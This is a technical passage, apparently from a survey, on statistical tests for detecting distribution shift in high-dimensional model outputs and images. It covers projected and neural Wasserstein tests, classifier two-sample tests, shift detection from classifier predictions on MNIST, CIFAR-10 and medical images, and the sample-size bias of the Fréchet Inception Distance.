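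| Source of error | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| W1 rate, k = 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| W1 rate, k = 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| W1 rate, k = 10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Search over 768 dimensions | 0.84 | 0.10 |

*In units of σ, with constants dropped.*

With a million outputs per sample, the search accounts for most of the error if k is at most 6. The result is still far more accurate than the plug-in estimate, which in the earlier example gave a W2 distance of at least 36 when the true distance was 0.5.

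Searching for an unknown direction takes more samples for the same reason that testing many coordinates requires a Bonferroni correction. In any one direction, the projected distance fluctuates by about σ/√n. The largest of N such fluctuations is about √(log N) times as big, which is a small increase for 768 coordinates. But the number of clearly different directions in d dimensions grows exponentially with d, so searching all of them makes this factor proportional to √d.

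Suppose nothing has changed and the coordinates are independent standard normal variables. The two sample means still differ by a vector of length about √(2d/n), and the search can always choose the direction of that vector. With 10,000 outputs per sample in 768 dimensions, the max-sliced distance between two samples from an unchanged model is therefore at least about 0.39.

### A cost that tests cannot avoid

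Niles-Weed and Rigollet also prove that every estimator has a worst-case error of at least order σ√(d/n), even for k = 1. In their hard case, the reference outputs are standard normal, and the new outputs have variance 1 + β along one unknown direction and 1 in all others. When β is below order √(d/n), no test can reliably tell the two distributions apart, so no estimator can measure the distance between them accurately.

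The proof concerns a test, so the factor of d remains even when the auditor wants only a yes-or-no answer. Detecting a 50% rise in variance takes about 190 outputs per sample if the auditor knows the direction, but on the order of d/β² if not, or about 3,000 in 768 dimensions. A shift of the mean takes fewer outputs to detect because the number needed grows only as √d.

The auditor can detect the variance change without searching over directions, by summing the squared differences between the entries of the two sample covariance matrices and subtracting the average contribution of noise. The change adds β² to this total, which fluctuates by about d/n, so the test works once n is of order d/β².

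### Recovering the directions

The auditor may also learn what has changed from the best direction found. For k = 1, Niles-Weed and Rigollet show that the squared sine of the angle between this direction and the true one is, on average, at most the error bound divided by the true distance. With a distance of 0.5 and σ = 1 in 768 dimensions, this gives an angle of about 27 degrees at a million outputs, ignoring constant factors. At 10,000 outputs the bound exceeds 1, so it doesn't limit the angle.

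When k is greater than 1, the theorem guarantees only that the recovered subspace shares approximately one line with U. A stronger result would need further assumptions. If the auditor searches for three directions and the distributions differ in only one, the data cannot determine the other two.

The perpendicular parts of real outputs rarely have exactly the same distribution. If their distributions are a Wasserstein distance η apart, the error bound grows by η, provided that the perpendicular part is still independent of the part in U. Suppose the mean moves by 0.5 in one direction and the standard deviation rises by 2% in each of the other 767. The changes in standard deviation alone give a W2 distance of 0.02 × √767, or 0.55, and the full distance is 0.75. The largest one-dimensional projected distance is still 0.50, because the increase in spread is tiny in any single direction.

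The max-sliced distance is zero only if P = Q, but it can be close to zero even when P and Q differ substantially. For example, rescaling each standard normal vector in 768 dimensions to length exactly √768 produces a W2 distance of about 0.71, but the distance in any one direction is less than 0.001. Comparing the lengths of the vectors would reveal the change immediately.

### Why the search is hard to carry out

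All these guarantees assume that the search finds the best directions. In 768 dimensions, a random search would take more than 10^230 attempts to come within 30 degrees of the right direction. Practical algorithms instead improve an initial guess step by step, so they can stop at a local maximum.

Niles-Weed and Rigollet give evidence that no efficient algorithm can solve the problem in general. They use the statistical query model, in which an algorithm submits a function f with values between 0 and 1 and an oracle returns an approximate average of f over the distribution. The algorithm has no access to individual outputs. If the true average is a, the oracle's error can be as large as the larger of √(a(1 − a)/t) and 1/t, which is roughly the error of an average over t outputs.

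They prove that, for some constant c > 0, estimating W1 to within order 1/√d can take at least 2^(cd) queries, even when k = 1 and each answer is as accurate as an average over 2^(cd) outputs. But the error bound for projection pursuit falls to 1/√d when n is about d² log n, which in 768 dimensions is about 9.5 million outputs, ignoring constants. A sample of that size would contain enough information for the estimate, but an algorithm might not be able to extract it in a feasible time.

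In the hard case, the new outputs concentrate along a hidden direction v near m values spaced about 1/√m apart, where m is proportional to d. In all perpendicular directions, they are standard normal. Niles-Weed and Rigollet choose the weights of the m values so that the first 2m − 1 moments match those of a standard normal variable. Any polynomial of degree below 2m therefore has the same average under the new outputs as under the reference. Directions far from v also show almost no difference, so a step-by-step search has no information about which way to move. The proof shows that even deciding whether this pattern is present takes exponentially many queries, so the result applies to tests as well as estimates.

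The statistical query model covers methods that use data only through averages, which include nearly all common machine-learning procedures, as Niles-Weed and Rigollet note. It excludes algorithms that exploit exact relations between individual data points. Gaussian elimination, for example, can find which bits a parity function depends on from a modest number of noise-free examples, while a statistical query algorithm would need exponentially many queries. Niles-Weed and Rigollet therefore only conjecture that no efficient algorithm exists. The result also concerns the worst case and does not specify c, so it gives no figure for 768 dimensions. Many ordinary changes to a model probably alter a mean or a variance somewhere, which averages can reveal.

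### Learning and testing on different data

A direction chosen to separate two samples will separate them even if both come from the same distribution. With 384 outputs per sample in 768 dimensions, there is almost always a direction along which all reference outputs project to one value and all new outputs to another. So a large distance between the projected samples, or a plot in which they look distinct, is not by itself evidence of a shift.

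One solution is to repeat the search after every shuffle in a permutation test, so that it inflates the statistic for the shuffled samples as much as for the real ones. This uses all the data for both learning and testing, but 100 shuffles require 101 searches. The alternative is to split the data, learn the directions on one part and test on the other. The projection is then fixed before testing, so the test is an ordinary one in k dimensions, though with fewer outputs. With either method, a search that stops at a poor local maximum lowers the power but does not raise the false-alarm rate.

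### Linear projections

Wang, Gao and Xie (2020), in *Two-sample Test using Projected Wasserstein Distance*, built a test on the largest W1 distance over k-dimensional projections. They first derived an alarm threshold from theory that depends on n, k and the typical length of an output. The number of coordinates, d, doesn't enter the threshold directly, but the typical length grows as √d when the coordinates have equal spread, which brings back an error of order √(d/n). The theoretical threshold was also too cautious in practice, so they set the threshold using 100 shuffles instead.

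In their simulations, k was 3 and each sample contained 75 or 100 normally distributed vectors. To test a mean shift, they shifted the mean of one coordinate out of 60 or 120 by 1. To test a variance change, they raised the variance of two coordinates out of 30 or 60 from 1 to 4. Averaged over 100 trials, the projected test was more powerful than a Gaussian kernel test with the median bandwidth in both cases, especially in higher dimensions.

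The result for the mean shift is surprising because the kernel test is close to the best available for a mean shift in an unknown direction. Hu and Lin (2026), in *Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests*, found the opposite ranking for a mean shift with correlated coordinates. With 250 outputs per sample in 500 dimensions, the projected test had 14% power and the kernel test had 34%. For a change in variance, their results support Wang and colleagues, with 50% power for the projected test and 7% for the kernel test.

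### Kernel projections

A linear projection can miss a change that appears only in a nonlinear combination of coordinates. *Two-Sample Test with Kernel Projected Wasserstein Distance* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2021) replaces the linear projection with a function that maps each output to three numbers. The function is a weighted sum of the output's kernel similarities to the training outputs, with a limit on the function's overall size.

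1. Split both samples into a training part and a test part.
2. On the training part, look for the weights that maximise the Wasserstein distance between the mapped samples.
3. Keep the function fixed, map the test part and compute the distance.
4. Shuffle the labels of the mapped test outputs 100 times to get a p-value.

Step 2 uses only the similarities between outputs, so once these are computed, its running time does not depend on the number of coordinates. The running time grows as the cube of the sample size. The algorithm is guaranteed to reach only a point that small steps cannot improve. The p-value in step 4 is the share of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one. This share does not count the unshuffled order, so rejecting at p ≤ 0.05 allows a false-alarm rate of up to 6/101, or 5.9%.

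Wang and colleagues prove that when there is no shift, the distance between two samples shrinks as the samples grow, at a rate set by the number of mapped dimensions, not the number of coordinates. As with MMD, a small sampling error does not guarantee high power.

Their experiment with real images used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image. The new distribution took 85% of its images from the whole collection and 15% from the digit 1 alone. This raised the share of ones from about 11% to about 25%.

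| Images per sample for training, and again for testing | Kernel projection | Linear projection | MMD with tuned bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 66% | 30% | 70% |
| 250 | 79% | 37% | 78% |
| 300 | 93% | 52% | 87% |
| 500 | 100% | 78% | 99% |

*Power at a level of 5%, from Wang and colleagues.*

The kernel projection clearly beats the linear one but is only slightly better than an MMD test whose bandwidth has also been tuned on training data. It reaches a power of about 80% with 500 images per sample in total. An auditor who suspected a change in the digit 1 and had a perfect digit recogniser could instead compare the shares of ones, which would take about 130 images per sample for the same power.

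Linear projections did as well as kernel projections, or better, in the simulations with normal vectors. When three coordinates changed from variance 1 to variance 4, both projected tests kept their power as the number of coordinates grew, while the other tests lost power. When the variance rose to 5 along three directions not aligned with the coordinates, the linear version did slightly better. The kernel version generally had the highest power for mixtures of two normal distributions, with 200 outputs per sample.

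### Neural Wasserstein tests

Tests based on these distances also require choosing the number of directions, k. In 2025, Hu and Lin proposed a test with k = 1, which compares samples by the max-sliced distance and sets the threshold by bootstrapping (repeatedly resampling the data). In their 2026 paper, they note that using a single direction can reduce power and that resampling is slow. Their neural Wasserstein test uses several values of k and needs no resampling.

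1. Split each sample in half.
2. On the first half, look for the k directions with the largest W1 distance between the projected samples. A penalty can favour directions that involve few coordinates.
3. On the same half, train a small neural network that takes the projected outputs and returns a score. The training maximises the difference between the average scores of the two samples, so the network approximates the best 1-Lipschitz function in the dual form of W1.
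4. On the second half, compute the difference between the average scores and divide it by its standard error.

If nothing has changed, the result of step 4 is approximately a standard normal variable, however many coordinates the outputs have, because the score is fixed before the second half is used. Hu and Lin compute this result for nine combinations of k (1, 5 or 10) and penalty strength, remove the correlations between the nine results, and take the largest absolute value. This raises the alarm threshold from 1.96 to about 2.77. They also tried learning the directions and the network together, but this often gave unsatisfactory power.

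They compared the test with several others on four kinds of change, with 250 outputs per sample and 500 repetitions:

- **Mean:** the first coordinate moves by 0.64, and the shifts in later coordinates fall off with the cube of their position.
- **Variance:** the variance of the first coordinate rises from 1 to 7.4, and the increases fall off in the same way.
- **Shape:** five coordinates change from a mixture of two normal distributions to a single normal distribution with the same mean and variance.
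- **Dependence:** 60 coordinates become more strongly correlated, while the distribution of each one stays the same.

| Change | Neural Wasserstein | Linear projection | Kernel discriminant | Gaussian kernel MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 91% → 68% | 69% → 14% | 74% → 17% | 91% → 34% |
| Variance | 100% → 100% | 100% → 50% | 98% → 15% | 96% → 7% |
| Shape | 100% → 100% | 100% → 12% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 8% |
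| Dependence | 100% → 100% | 100% → 14% | 100% → 98% | 94% → 5% |

*Power in 60 dimensions → power in 500 dimensions, from Hu and Lin.*

An MMD test with a kernel learned by a deep network had at most 12% power against any of the four changes in 500 dimensions. When Hu and Lin replaced the penalty with a direct limit on the number of nonzero entries in the directions, the neural test's power against the mean shift rose from 68% to 93%. This version may raise slightly too many false alarms, with rates of 5.8% for normal outputs and 7.0% for non-normal ones.

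The changes in mean and variance suit a test that favours few coordinates, because almost all of the difference lies in the first coordinate. A much simpler test, which checks each coordinate separately with a Bonferroni correction, would also do well there, with a power above 99% for the mean shift in 500 dimensions. The neural test is more valuable for the change in dependence, which no test of single coordinates can detect. The preference for few coordinates would no longer help if the changed directions were spread over all coordinates, as they may be inside a neural network.

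Hu and Lin's theory does not explain such high power with 250 outputs. Their theorem requires the projected distance to exceed a threshold. Ignoring constants, for n = 10,000, d = 768 and k = 1, that threshold is about 1,800 if the direction can use any number of coordinates and about 5 if it can use only one. A shift of one standard deviation would be below both thresholds.

The result also depends on how the data are split. Hu and Lin reduce this variation by combining the p-values from several random splits, with little gain beyond five splits. Splitting the data into equal halves gave the best overall power.

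### Training a classifier to tell the samples apart

In a classifier two-sample test, the auditor labels each output "reference" or "new", trains a classifier on half of the data to tell the two apart, and measures its accuracy on the other half. If nothing has changed, the labels are unrelated to the outputs, and the expected accuracy is 50%. An accuracy well above that is evidence of a shift. A linear classifier also gives a direction, and Wang and colleagues mention two earlier tests that project onto a direction learned this way.

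Learning the direction increases the number of outputs needed to detect the mean shift of length 0.5 in 768 dimensions. For 80% power at a level of 5%, a classifier that uses the difference between the two training means as its direction needs about 1,500 outputs per sample, split equally between training and testing. The learned direction is poor, and the classifier gets only about 53% of the test outputs right, but 1,500 test outputs, half from each sample, are enough to distinguish that from 50%. Comparing the average projections of the two test samples, instead of counting correct answers, reduces the total to about 1,200 per sample. The test based on the squared length of the mean difference, which requires no split, needed 812 per sample.

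Accuracy on the training half wouldn't show whether the distribution has shifted, because with 750 training outputs per sample in 768 dimensions, some linear classifier can usually separate the two samples perfectly even when the distribution hasn't changed.

The neural Wasserstein test closely resembles a classifier test, since both learn a score on one half of the data and apply it to the other. A classifier learns which outputs are more probable under one distribution than the other, regardless of how far the probability mass has moved. The Wasserstein score can differ between two outputs by no more than the distance between them, so it gives more weight to changes that move mass a long way. The kernel discriminant test in Hu and Lin's comparison is closer to a classifier. It nearly matched the neural test on changes in shape and dependence but lost most of its power on changes in mean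 and variance in 500 dimensions.

Counting correct answers is especially inefficient when a change is rare. Suppose 1% of new outputs contain something that never occurs in the reference, and the classifier labels exactly those outputs "new". Its accuracy is then 50.5%, and detecting the change takes about 15,500 test outputs per sample if the auditor sets the threshold as if each answer's correctness were a coin toss. Comparing how many outputs in each sample the classifier labels "new" takes about 800 per sample.

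## Image classifiers: testing for shift in their predictions

The tests in the previous section used part of the sample to learn where two distributions differ. An auditor who monitors an image classifier can use the classifier itself to reduce the dimension of the images, without needing new data to train it. The classifier turns several thousand pixel values into one probability per class, and the auditor can compare those probabilities before and after a suspected change. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) tested this idea against the alternatives and did much to make dimension reduction the usual first step in detecting shift in images.

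### Why a change in the labels reaches the predictions

The idea of testing a classifier's predictions for shift comes from *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018). In its example, a hospital uses a model to predict pneumonia from chest X-rays. For months the model flags about 0.1% of patients, and then in January it flags 5%. Since the model is the same, the X-rays must have changed. A plausible reason is that more patients have pneumonia, while the disease still looks the same on an X-ray. The paper calls this label shift, meaning that the proportions of the classes change but the distribution of images within each class does not.

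Under label shift, a classifier keeps making each kind of error at the same rate. Suppose a model flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it. If a share q of patients has pneumonia, the model flags a share 0.1 + 0.7q of all patients. When q rises from 5% to 10%, the flagged share rises from 13.5% to 17%. For any number of classes,

predicted class shares = C × true class shares,

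where C is the confusion matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that the classifier predicts class i for an image of class j. If C has an inverse, different true shares always give different predicted shares, so the predicted shares change exactly when the true ones do. The auditor can also multiply the new predicted shares by the inverse to estimate the new true shares, without labelling any new images.

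The classifier doesn't have to be accurate for this to work, but it must distinguish between the classes to some extent. If it flags sick and healthy patients at the same rate, C has no inverse, and the share of patients flagged stays the same even when the share who are sick changes. The reference data must also contain every class that occurs in the new data, so the method doesn't work when a new disease appears.

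The model's errors make a shift harder to detect even when C has an inverse. In the example, detecting the rise from 5% to 10% takes about 430 patients per sample with true labels and about 1,650 with the model's predictions, at the usual level and power. These sample sizes don't depend on the number of pixels in the images. Lipton and colleagues removed half of the images of the digit 5 from part of the MNIST collection. A test on a classifier's predictions detected this more often than a kernel test on the images, and did nearly as well as a test on the true labels.

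Without the label shift assumption, a test on predictions still has the right false-alarm rate, because the distribution of predictions can't change unless the distribution of images does. But the test can miss a real shift, since images can change in ways that leave the distribution of predictions the same. How often this happens is an empirical question.

### The experiment

Rabanser and colleagues used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 3,072 values per image. They left the reference images alone and changed the test images in ten ways:

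- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100 (pixel values normally run from 0 to 255).
- A small, medium or large combination of rotation, sideways movement and zoom, with rotations of up to 10, 40 or 90 degrees.
- Adversarial changes, which are slight alterations calculated to make a classifier err.
- Removal of images from class 0.
- Removal of images from class 0, with a medium rotation, movement and zoom applied to half of the images.
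- Removal of every class except class 0, together with a medium rotation, movement and zoom.

Each change affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. Two collections, three percentages and five random splits of the data gave 30 runs for each kind of shift at each sample size, from 10 to 10,000 test images.

Before testing for shift, Rabanser and colleagues reduced each image to at most 32 numbers. They tried 32 principal components (the directions in which the training images vary most), 32 random projections, and 32 numbers from an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it), using both a trained autoencoder and one with random weights. They also tried the ten class probabilities from a classifier trained on reference images, and that classifier's top class alone. For comparison, they tested the raw pixels.

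They tested most of these summaries with an MMD test using the median bandwidth, and with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test on each number separately, with a Bonferroni correction. The KS statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples. For the top class, they compared class counts with a chi-squared test. They also ran a classifier two-sample test, training a domain classifier to tell reference images from test images.

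| Summary and test | 50 images | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities, one by one | 47% | 47% | 65% | 70% | 79% |
| Untrained autoencoder, one by one | 27% | 33% | 49% | 56% | 77% |
| Raw pixels, one by one | 26% | 36% | 47% | 54% | 72% |
| Principal components, one by one | 30% | 36% | 46% | 54% | 63% |
| Random projections, one by one | 23% | 27% | 42% | 55% | 68% |
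| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 40% | 43% | 53% | 61% | – |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 22% | 28% | 44% | 55% | – |
| Class probabilities, MMD | 25% | 35% | 47% | 50% | – |
| Top class, chi-squared | 12% | 22% | 40% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | 11% | 21% | 42% | 51% | 67% |

*Share of shifts detected at a level of 5%, averaged over all ten kinds, by number of test images, from Rabanser and colleagues. The MMD tests stopped at 1,000 images because their cost grows with the square of the sample size.*

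These averages combine very easy and very hard shifts, so the power against a particular shift can be well above or below 70%. With 1,000 images, tests on the class probabilities detected 87% of the shifts with large noise but only 10% of those with small noise.

### Why the class probabilities did best

Tests on the class probabilities detected shift as often with 50 images as tests on raw pixels did with 500. Having fewer tests to correct for explains little of this tenfold difference. For a given gap between cumulative distributions, applying the Bonferroni correction for 784 pixels instead of ten probabilities multiplies the number of images a KS test needs by 1.7, and correcting for 3,072 values multiplies it by 2.

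Most of the advantage probably comes from what the classifier has learned. Rotating a digit changes many pixels, but the distribution of values at any one pixel may change only slightly. The classifier combines the pixels, and its confidence drops when a digit is unlike those it was trained on. The top class alone loses much of this information, because it stays the same when its probability falls from 99.9% to 90%.

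This may also be why MMD did worse on the same probabilities. A trained classifier is usually almost certain, so two images it assigns to different classes have probability vectors about √2 apart. Most pairs are of different classes, so the median distance, which MMD uses as its bandwidth, is also about √2. A fall in confidence from 99.9% to 99% is tiny on that scale. The KS test depends only on the order of the values, so it can detect such a fall if it is consistent.

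### What the predictions missed

Even with 10,000 images, tests on the class probabilities detected small noise in only three of 30 runs (10%), barely above the false-alarm rate. They detected medium noise in 37% of runs.

The poor results for removing class 0 are more surprising, since this is pure label shift. The detection rate was 7% at 200 images, 40% at 1,000 and 70% at 10,000. A short calculation suggests that this is largely due to the KS test. Suppose the classifier is perfect and always certain. Removing every image of class 0 lowers its share from 10% to zero, a gap of 0.10. Removing half gives a gap of 0.047, and removing a tenth gives 0.009. With ten tests and samples of equal size, the alarm threshold is about 1.73√(2/n), which falls below these gaps at about 600, 2,700 and 72,000 images. At 10,000 images the test should therefore detect the two larger removals and usually miss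 the smallest, for a detection rate of about two-thirds, close to the published 70%.

The KS threshold is high because it allows for chance gaps in the middle of a distribution, where they are largest. Comparing the ten class shares directly, with the same correction, would detect the complete removal of one class with 80% power at about 120 images per sample.

Some of the shifts the tests detected were harmless. Rabanser and colleagues detected a shift between MNIST's official training and test sets, which should have the same distribution. They found that the sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right, but this caused no noticeable harm to the classifier.

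### A partial reproduction

In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the experiment before applying similar tests to data from an online retailer. They reran MMD and the one-by-one tests on pixels and on random projections. Their detection rates differed from the 2018 figures by an average of 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the method. They did not rerun the tests on class probabilities, so their work supports the figures for the weaker methods but does not confirm that testing class probabilities works best.

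Their results do show that tests on pixels can miss adversarial shifts. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the one-by-one tests detected none of these shifts, and MMD detected 7%. In the 2018 experiment, tests on class probabilities detected 83% of adversarial shifts across both collections. Adversarial changes barely alter the pixels but are designed to alter the predictions, so testing the predictions is the best way to detect them.

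Pullu and colleagues also tested artificial data streams in which the relation between features and labels changed. KS tests run on one variable at a time missed every change in two of the five families of streams, while kernel and projection tests detected them all. Testing class probabilities one at a time likewise misses shifts that change only the dependence between them.

### Hospital X-rays

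In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024), Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues used 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. They tested for shift in a classifier's outputs for 14 findings, in a 512-number summary from an autoencoder, and in both together. They used MMD for all three, so they did not test the best combination from 2018.

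The first shift was a real one, caused by the arrival of COVID-19 in 2020. With 500 images in each sample, the combined test detected the shift after some delay, while a standard measure of the classifier's accuracy hardly changed.

To create artificial shifts, Kore and colleagues drew 4,000 images per sample and replaced part of the new sample with images from one group of patients. Replacing 5% with images from patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but for patients over 65 it took 30%. They could not explain the difference, but part of it arises because the older patients were already a majority. If a group makes up a share s of the patients, replacing a fraction x of the sample with images from that group raises its share by only x(1 − s). The young patients' share rose by 4.7 percentage points from 6%, and the older patients' by 11.4 points from 62%. This cannot be the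 whole explanation, because a shift towards outpatients was harder to detect than one towards inpatients, although outpatients were the smaller group.

When the added patients were men, the combined test with 4,000 images per sample detected the shift once the added men made up 40% of the new sample. With 500 images per sample, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even when they made up 50%. If half of the patients are normally men, replacing 40% of the sample with men raises their share to 70%. Comparing the sex recorded in patients' files would detect that change with only about 90 patients per sample, so an auditor who has such records should test them as well as the images.

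The test on the classifier's outputs was nearly as sensitive as the combined test, which was usually more sensitive than the test on the autoencoder alone. This agrees with the 2018 ranking, but a classifier for 14 findings has to retain more information about each patient than one trained for a single disease.

### Shifts that do not affect the diagnosis

Any reduction gives some different images the same summary, so there are some shifts it cannot detect. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledged this but speculated that such shifts would be very rare unless someone designed them. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) found that they are not rare in medical images.

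They compared separate tests on each class probability with MMD tests on image features, the numbers a network computes in its last layer before classification. The images were chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. When the proportion of patients with a disease changed, the tests on class probabilities did clearly better than those on features. When the patients' sex changed in the chest X-rays, the tests on class probabilities detected fewer than 5% of the shifts, no better than the false-alarm rate. For a change in the mix of mammography scanners, with 250 new examinations of four images each, they detected 25%. The tests on features detected at least 80%, except when the features came from a network with random weights.

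One of the networks that supplied features was the diagnostic classifier itself, so its features still contained information about the scanner that was mostly missing from its class probabilities. Roschewitz and colleagues used ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features in its last layer. With four classes, the probabilities depend on only three directions in that space, so a shift of the mean in any perpendicular direction has no effect on them. If the shift's direction is random, the three directions retain on average 3/2,048 of its squared length. Noise and rotation showed up in the 2018 predictions because they make objects harder to recognise, which a new scanner may not do to a disease.

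Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, compared tests on the features of networks that classify aerial photographs, and found that the ranking of the tests varied with the network and the shift. One network's accuracy fell from 98% to 84% on photographs from a different collection. A test that adds up the squared gaps between cumulative distributions detected this shift at a high rate with only 16 images, while others needed more. They measured detection rates only on shifted images, so a test that raises too many false alarms would also score well.

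Another option is to train a domain classifier, which can learn any visible difference, whether or not it matters for the diagnosis. In *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*, Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023) compared this with a learned kernel and with separate tests on each class probability. They concluded that domain classifiers could be particularly useful for monitoring medical products already on the market. However, the auditor has to train a new classifier for every comparison.

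### Testing predictions and features together

Roschewitz and colleagues' solution is to test both the class probabilities and the features, with one Bonferroni correction for all the tests. With four classes, adding the feature test raises the number of tests from four to five, so a comparison of averages needs about 5% more images. The feature test's significance level falls from 5%, if it were run alone, to 1%. If its sample size follows the earlier formula for the squared mean difference, it needs about 27% more images than it would alone.

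Using both also helps to find the cause of an alarm. Roschewitz and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. Estimate the new class shares from the predictions, as one would under label shift.
2. Resample the reference images so that their class shares match the estimate.
3. Compare the features again. If they no longer differ significantly, attribute the alarm to a change in the class shares.
4. If the features still differ, the images themselves have changed. Compare the predictions again. If they differed before the resampling but no longer do, conclude that the class shares have changed too.

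The first step can go wrong when the images have changed. If a new scanner makes the classifier flag more patients, the estimate will show a false rise in disease, and the resampling may then remove the difference in predictions. The third step depends on sample size, because a test with too few images may find no remaining difference even when the scanner has changed. The auditor would then wrongly conclude that the shift came from a change in the patients.

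## Image generators: comparing means and covariances of activations

Researchers who build image generators also compare features from a trained network, but usually to measure how close generated images come to real ones and whether a new generator comes closer than an old one, rather than to detect a shift. With 2,048 features per image, estimating the full Wasserstein distance could take exponentially many images. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids this by using only the mean and covariance matrix of each set of features. *CADMA* (2026) still describes FID as the dominant benchmark in image generation.

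### The distance between two fitted normal distributions

The features come from Inception, a classifier trained on the labelled photographs of the ImageNet collection. One of its last layers turns each image into 2,048 numbers. Let μ and A be the mean and covariance matrix of these numbers for real images, and ν and B those for generated images. Then

FID = ‖μ − ν‖² + Tr(A) + Tr(B) − 2 Tr( (A^(1/2) B A^(1/2))^(1/2) ),

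where Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries and M^(1/2) is the matrix whose square is M. For two normal distributions this is exactly the squared W2 distance. If the features are uncorrelated in both sets, with standard deviations σ_i and τ_i, the three trace terms reduce to the sum of (σ_i − τ_i)². Raising one standard deviation from 1 to 1.2 therefore adds 0.04, as much as moving one mean by 0.2.

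For distributions that are not normal, FID is at most the squared W2 distance. This is because the average squared distance of a transport plan depends only on the means, the covariances and the covariance between X and Y, and a plan between normal distributions with the same means and covariances can reproduce all of these. A large FID therefore shows that the distributions are far apart, but they can also be far apart when FID is small.

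### Two million covariance entries

FID requires estimating 2,048 means and 2,048 × 2,049/2 = 2,098,176 distinct covariance entries for each set of images. Errors in these estimates push FID upwards, because they make identical distributions look different and a squared distance cannot be negative.

Suppose both samples contain n images from the same normal distribution, with independent features of variance 1. The mean term averages 2d/n, which is 0.41 at n = 10,000. The trace terms are approximately a quarter of the sum of squared differences between the d² entries of the two sample covariance matrices. Each squared difference averages about 2/n, so the trace terms average about d²/(2n), or 210. Nearly all of the bias therefore comes from the covariances.

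Real features give a smaller bias. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) compared the training and test images of CIFAR-10, which should have nearly the same distribution. At 10,000 images, FID was about 8.1 and still falling. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives an expansion of the bias. If the real and generated images have the same covariance matrix, two of its principal directions with variances a and b add about ab/((a + b)n) to the bias for each sample of size n. This is less than the smaller variance divided by n, so directions in which the features hardly vary add almost nothing.

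With 2,048 images or fewer, the sample covariance matrix is singular. Subtracting the sample mean leaves at most n − 1 independent vectors, so the sample has no variation in at least one direction. The formula still gives a number because it does not invert the matrix, but the missing variation raises the score as a real difference would. If the reference is known and has variance 1 in every direction, a sample of 1,025 images has no variation in at least 1,024 of the 2,048 directions. Each of those directions adds 1 to the score, so even a perfect generator scores at least 1,024.

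A usable sample must therefore be well above 2,048, and *MIND* (2026) attributes the usual sizes of 10,000 and 50,000 images to the need to estimate this matrix. The choice of 50,000 seems to be a custom rather than a calculated figure. Heusel and colleagues had already used 50,000 altered photographs of faces in their experiments. If the bias on CIFAR-10 falls as 1/n, increasing the sample from 10,000 to 50,000 images reduces it from about 8 to 1.6. This reduction matters because good generators have low scores. Chong and Forsyth's *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) reports 4.33 for StyleGAN, a generator of faces, at 50,000 images.

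### Rankings that depend on the sample size

The bias grows with the variance of a generator's features, so it differs between generators and can affect their ranking. A generator with less varied images can have an advantage.

Bińkowski and colleagues show this with a single feature. Suppose the real distribution is standard normal, one generator matches it exactly, and another differs only in having a standard deviation of 0.9. The generators' true FIDs are 0 and 0.01. With ten draws from each generator and a known reference distribution, the paper's formula gives average estimates of 0.155 for the perfect generator and 0.140 for the other.

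The same reversal occurs at realistic sizes. Bińkowski and colleagues simulated two generators with 2,048 features. They used normal variables and set negative values to zero, which makes the variables more like Inception's features.

| | Generator 1 | Generator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True FID | 1,123.0 | 1,114.8 |
| Average estimate, 50,000 images | 1,133.7 | 1,136.2 |
| Average estimate, 100,000 images | 1,128.0 | 1,126.4 |

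The worse generator ranked first in all 100 trials with 50,000 images, but the ranking was correct in all 100 trials with 100,000. The standard deviation of the estimates was at most 0.5, so repeating the measurement at 50,000 images would have made a researcher more confident in the wrong ranking.

Chong and Forsyth found the same problem in trained generators. They plotted FID against 1/n for several models and got nearly straight lines with very different slopes. Even two separately trained generators with the same architecture switched rank as n grew. Using the same number of images for every generator therefore does not make the comparison fair.

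### Extrapolating to infinitely many images

The straight lines also suggest a remedy, because their value at 1/n = 0 is the FID for an infinite sample. Chong and Forsyth estimate this value as follows.

1. Generate 50,000 images and compute their features.
2. Compute FID on 15 random subsets, with sizes spread evenly from 5,000 to 50,000.
3. Fit a straight line to FID as a function of 1/n and read off its value at zero.

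They checked the method by using a pool of 50,000 images to predict FID at 100,000, and the predictions were accurate. In the simulated example above, a line through the two average estimates gives 1,122.3 and 1,116.6. These are in the right order, and each is within 2 of its true value.

No method can completely remove the bias in FID for all distributions. Bińkowski and colleagues prove this by considering a generator that draws from one normal distribution with probability α and from another otherwise. The average of any statistic computed from n images is then a polynomial in α. But FID contains the standard deviation of the mixture, which is the square root of a quadratic in α and is not a polynomial.

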